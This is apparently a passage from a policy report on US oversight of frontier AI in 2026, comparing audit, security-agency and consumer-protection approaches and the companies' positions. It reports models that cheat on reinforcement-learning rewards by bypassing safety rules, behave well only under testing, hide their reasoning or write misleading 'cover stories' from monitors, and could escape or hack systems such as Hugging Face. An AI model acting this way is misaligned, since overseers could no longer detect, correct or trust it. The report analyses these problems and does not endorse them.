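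His proposal would require models above a computing threshold to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or government-authorized private organizations could run the tests. Officials could block a model only because of those dangers, and the law would include protections against political favoritism.

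The proposal also tries to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, under a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. Large developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months.

All of this depends on evaluators being able to recognize a dangerous model, and there is reason to doubt that they always can. The government's pre-release tests of Fable did not prevent the Amazon bypass. Some advanced models also seem to detect monitoring and hide their reasoning. An audit that misses the danger could make the public more confident in an unsafe model.

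Amodei's later proposals partly answer this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles from the essay Amodei published in November:

- required risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside companies with the same kind of access as employees
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors
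- slowing the progress of the most advanced models

The third of these would help with models that behave well only during tests, because an evaluator inside the company could check training records and notice that a model had learned to cheat. Someone who saw only the finished product might miss this. Evaluators could still be fooled, but UK AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, which is good evidence for requiring tests, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that a model is safe.

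Some safety advocates want more than Trahan has proposed. One group said the draft she released with Jay Obernolte did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called in September for action to slow AI development but did not say what Congress should do.

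### Put the security agencies in charge

Executive Order 14409 is the clearest official expression of the view that security agencies should lead. The reasoning behind the NSA's role in it appears to be:

1. The gravest risks from AI are cyberattacks, weapons and the theft of models by foreign governments.
2. Judging these risks takes secret information, such as how a weapon works or which networks an enemy has already entered.
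3. The security agencies have this information, along with cleared staff and secure computers.
4. Therefore, the security agencies should lead federal oversight of frontier models.

Mahmood partly agrees, arguing that only the federal government can comprehensively assess AI for national security purposes and coordinate classified assessments across agencies. But he wants Congress to strengthen CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, and does not conclude that the NSA should be in charge.

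The second and third premises are hard to dispute, so the case depends on the first. The NSA is a sensible choice if the worst danger is a criminal using AI to shut down a hospital. Its expertise is less useful if the worst danger is a model that deceives its own developer, since a classified hacking test might not detect the deception.

A supporter could reply that the two dangers overlap. A model usually needs some hacking skill to escape from a secure computer, and OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. On this view, a good cyber test would identify many of the models most likely to escape. That is a fair point, but the test would measure only whether a model could escape, not whether it was likely to try or whether it was deceiving its developer in ways that required no hacking.

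The incidents since June support giving the NSA an important role, but not the only one. Its expertise was clearly relevant to Mythos and the discoveries in cryptography, but less relevant to the AI agents on the Education Department's website, whose behavior a civilian office could have studied without access to classified information.

### Start with harms that AI already causes

Many consumer and civil liberties groups worry more about what companies and employers are doing with AI now. EPIC and Public Citizen have both defended the states' power to regulate AI. Barack Obama recently urged Democrats to campaign on protecting children from AI and on the jobs it might replace, and to discuss the economic effects "in very concrete ways," according to Superville and Tang. A case for putting present harms first looks like this:

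1. People are already suffering from biased decisions, fraud and chatbots that are unsafe for children.
2. Consumer protection and civil rights laws already forbid many of these harms, and states can fill some of the gaps.
3. The government should help people with known injuries before it turns to dangers that may never occur.
4. Therefore, federal oversight should center on enforcing and extending those laws.

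Opponents mainly reject the third premise. Consumer law generally punishes a company after it has hurt someone, which is acceptable for a misleading advertisement but not for an engineered virus. A rare disaster could also do more damage than years of smaller harms, so its low probability is not enough reason to put it last.

Supporters can reply that Congress does not have to choose between addressing present and future harms. Public Citizen objected to the Great American AI Act because it would take power from the states, not because it would make laboratories safer. Labor unions and other consumer advocates also opposed its freeze on state laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower, which makes the choice much less stark.

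The FTC used existing law to act against Rite Aid's use of facial recognition, but it dropped its order against Rytr after the administration's priorities changed. How well existing laws work for AI oversight therefore depends on who enforces them, as well as what they cover.

### What the companies want

The largest developers now ask for more federal oversight than the White House wants to impose. In September 2026 OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessments (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Leaders at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI support a coordinated slowdown for safety, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Microsoft wants mandatory government testing.

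Anthropic's proposal goes furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies need to improve their models more slowly because safety work cannot keep up. He would start with independent evaluators inside companies, then add regulation, then coordination among democratic governments. Eventually he wants agreements with China on testing, dangerous uses and the pace of development.

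These companies have a lot to gain from the right kind of regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company had been profitable for two straight quarters and was about to go public. A slowdown that applied equally to all companies could help the leader stay ahead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

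Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of "regulatory capture," which means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his June proposal would bring more accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. Amodei counters that Anthropic has long spent heavily on safety research and supported regulation even when this hurt its reputation.

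The proposal's effects on Anthropic are a better basis for judging it. The government could block Anthropic's models, and the assignment system would limit the company's choice of evaluators. Both would be real disadvantages. The computing threshold would exempt most small companies, so the proposal would do little to keep them out of the market. However, it could seriously burden a newer company about to train its first frontier model, which might lack the safety teams and experience with government testers that Anthropic already has.

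Sacks suspects the companies also want government approval to protect them from lawsuits. The five elements Amodei listed in June do not include such protection, and Congress could rule it out by stating in the law that passing a test does not excuse a developer from liability. Sacks is himself a technology investor, and lighter regulation could benefit companies he invests in.

### Staff who doubt their own models

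In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that these models are far more powerful than the ones the public can use. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

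The sources described two technical problems. The first arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, and some bypass safety rules if that raises their score. The second is that the most advanced models sometimes hide the written reasoning researchers use to check what a model is doing, or write a misleading "cover story."

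Some employees think researchers can solve these problems, while others want companies to stop training new models. Employees also disagree about keeping future frontier models for internal use. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if this cost it money, and that it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. A spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

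The report does not show how common these fears are, because its sources were anonymous and "many employees" could be a small share of the staff. The sources may also be more worried than colleagues who did not talk to a reporter. But they include people with direct knowledge of the models, and some of what they described has already happened in public, such as the Hugging Face hack. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who resigned over similar concerns, told television interviewers that developers were building minds "without understanding what it wants, or thinks." He wants international rules and cooperation with China as well as self-regulation by the industry.

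These accounts most weaken the case for leaving safety to the industry. If the people who build the models doubt that executives will act on the risks, the government has less reason to assume that they will. The talk of keeping the best models internal also matters because those models would fall outside any plan that begins when a company is ready to release a model, including the 30-day access period in Trump's order.

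They do not prove that binding rules would work, since an outside auditor would face the same deceptive models as the company's researchers. But an auditor would not lose a bonus or stock gains by recommending a delay.

### Where the five positions agree

Supporters of more money for CAISI come from at least three of the camps and include Trump's science adviser, OpenAI and senior House members of both parties. Supporters of the NSA have less need for a large CAISI, and consumer groups have mostly focused on other agencies. Still, better evidence about models would help anyone who had to enforce a safety law or choose software for a hospital.

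Despite this agreement, people disagree about what CAISI's findings should lead to. Mahmood wants them to inform the administration's AI strategy, Trahan wants developers to have legal duties, and Sacks objects to requiring government approval. A larger budget may appeal partly because it would let all of them postpone that argument.

Some of the other disagreements are about facts, and evidence could narrow them.

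| Question | What would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Would safety rules cost the United States its lead over China? | How long required tests delay releases, compared with the gap between American and Chinese models |
| Will companies restrain themselves? | Whether they keep the Joint Commitment when doing so would delay a profitable model |
| Can evaluators recognize dangerous models? | How often serious flaws appear after a model has passed its tests |
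| Does a hacking test also identify models that may escape control? | Whether models that deceive their developers tend to score above the NSA's threshold |

Officials could collect most of this evidence without settling the larger argument. But they would have to publish some of it, and the NSA's threshold and many of CAISI's results are secret.

Other disagreements are about values. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying AI by a year could lead to many more deaths. Two people could accept that estimate and agree on the chance that a rushed model would cause a disaster, yet disagree about whether to delay because one cares more about avoiding the worst outcome. They could also disagree about whether a company, a president or a regulator should be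 allowed to make that choice for everyone else.

The public seems to favor more regulation, but there is little sound polling on which of these five positions people prefer. The analysis of regulation and China cites a poll in which about eight in ten Americans supported more AI regulation, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. A parent worried about chatbots and a banker worried about hackers could both have answered yes. The result is a problem for politicians who want no new rules, but it does not show whether the public would rather give the job to the FTC, the NSA or an outside auditor, or how long people would wait for a new medicine while someone tested the model that might discover it.
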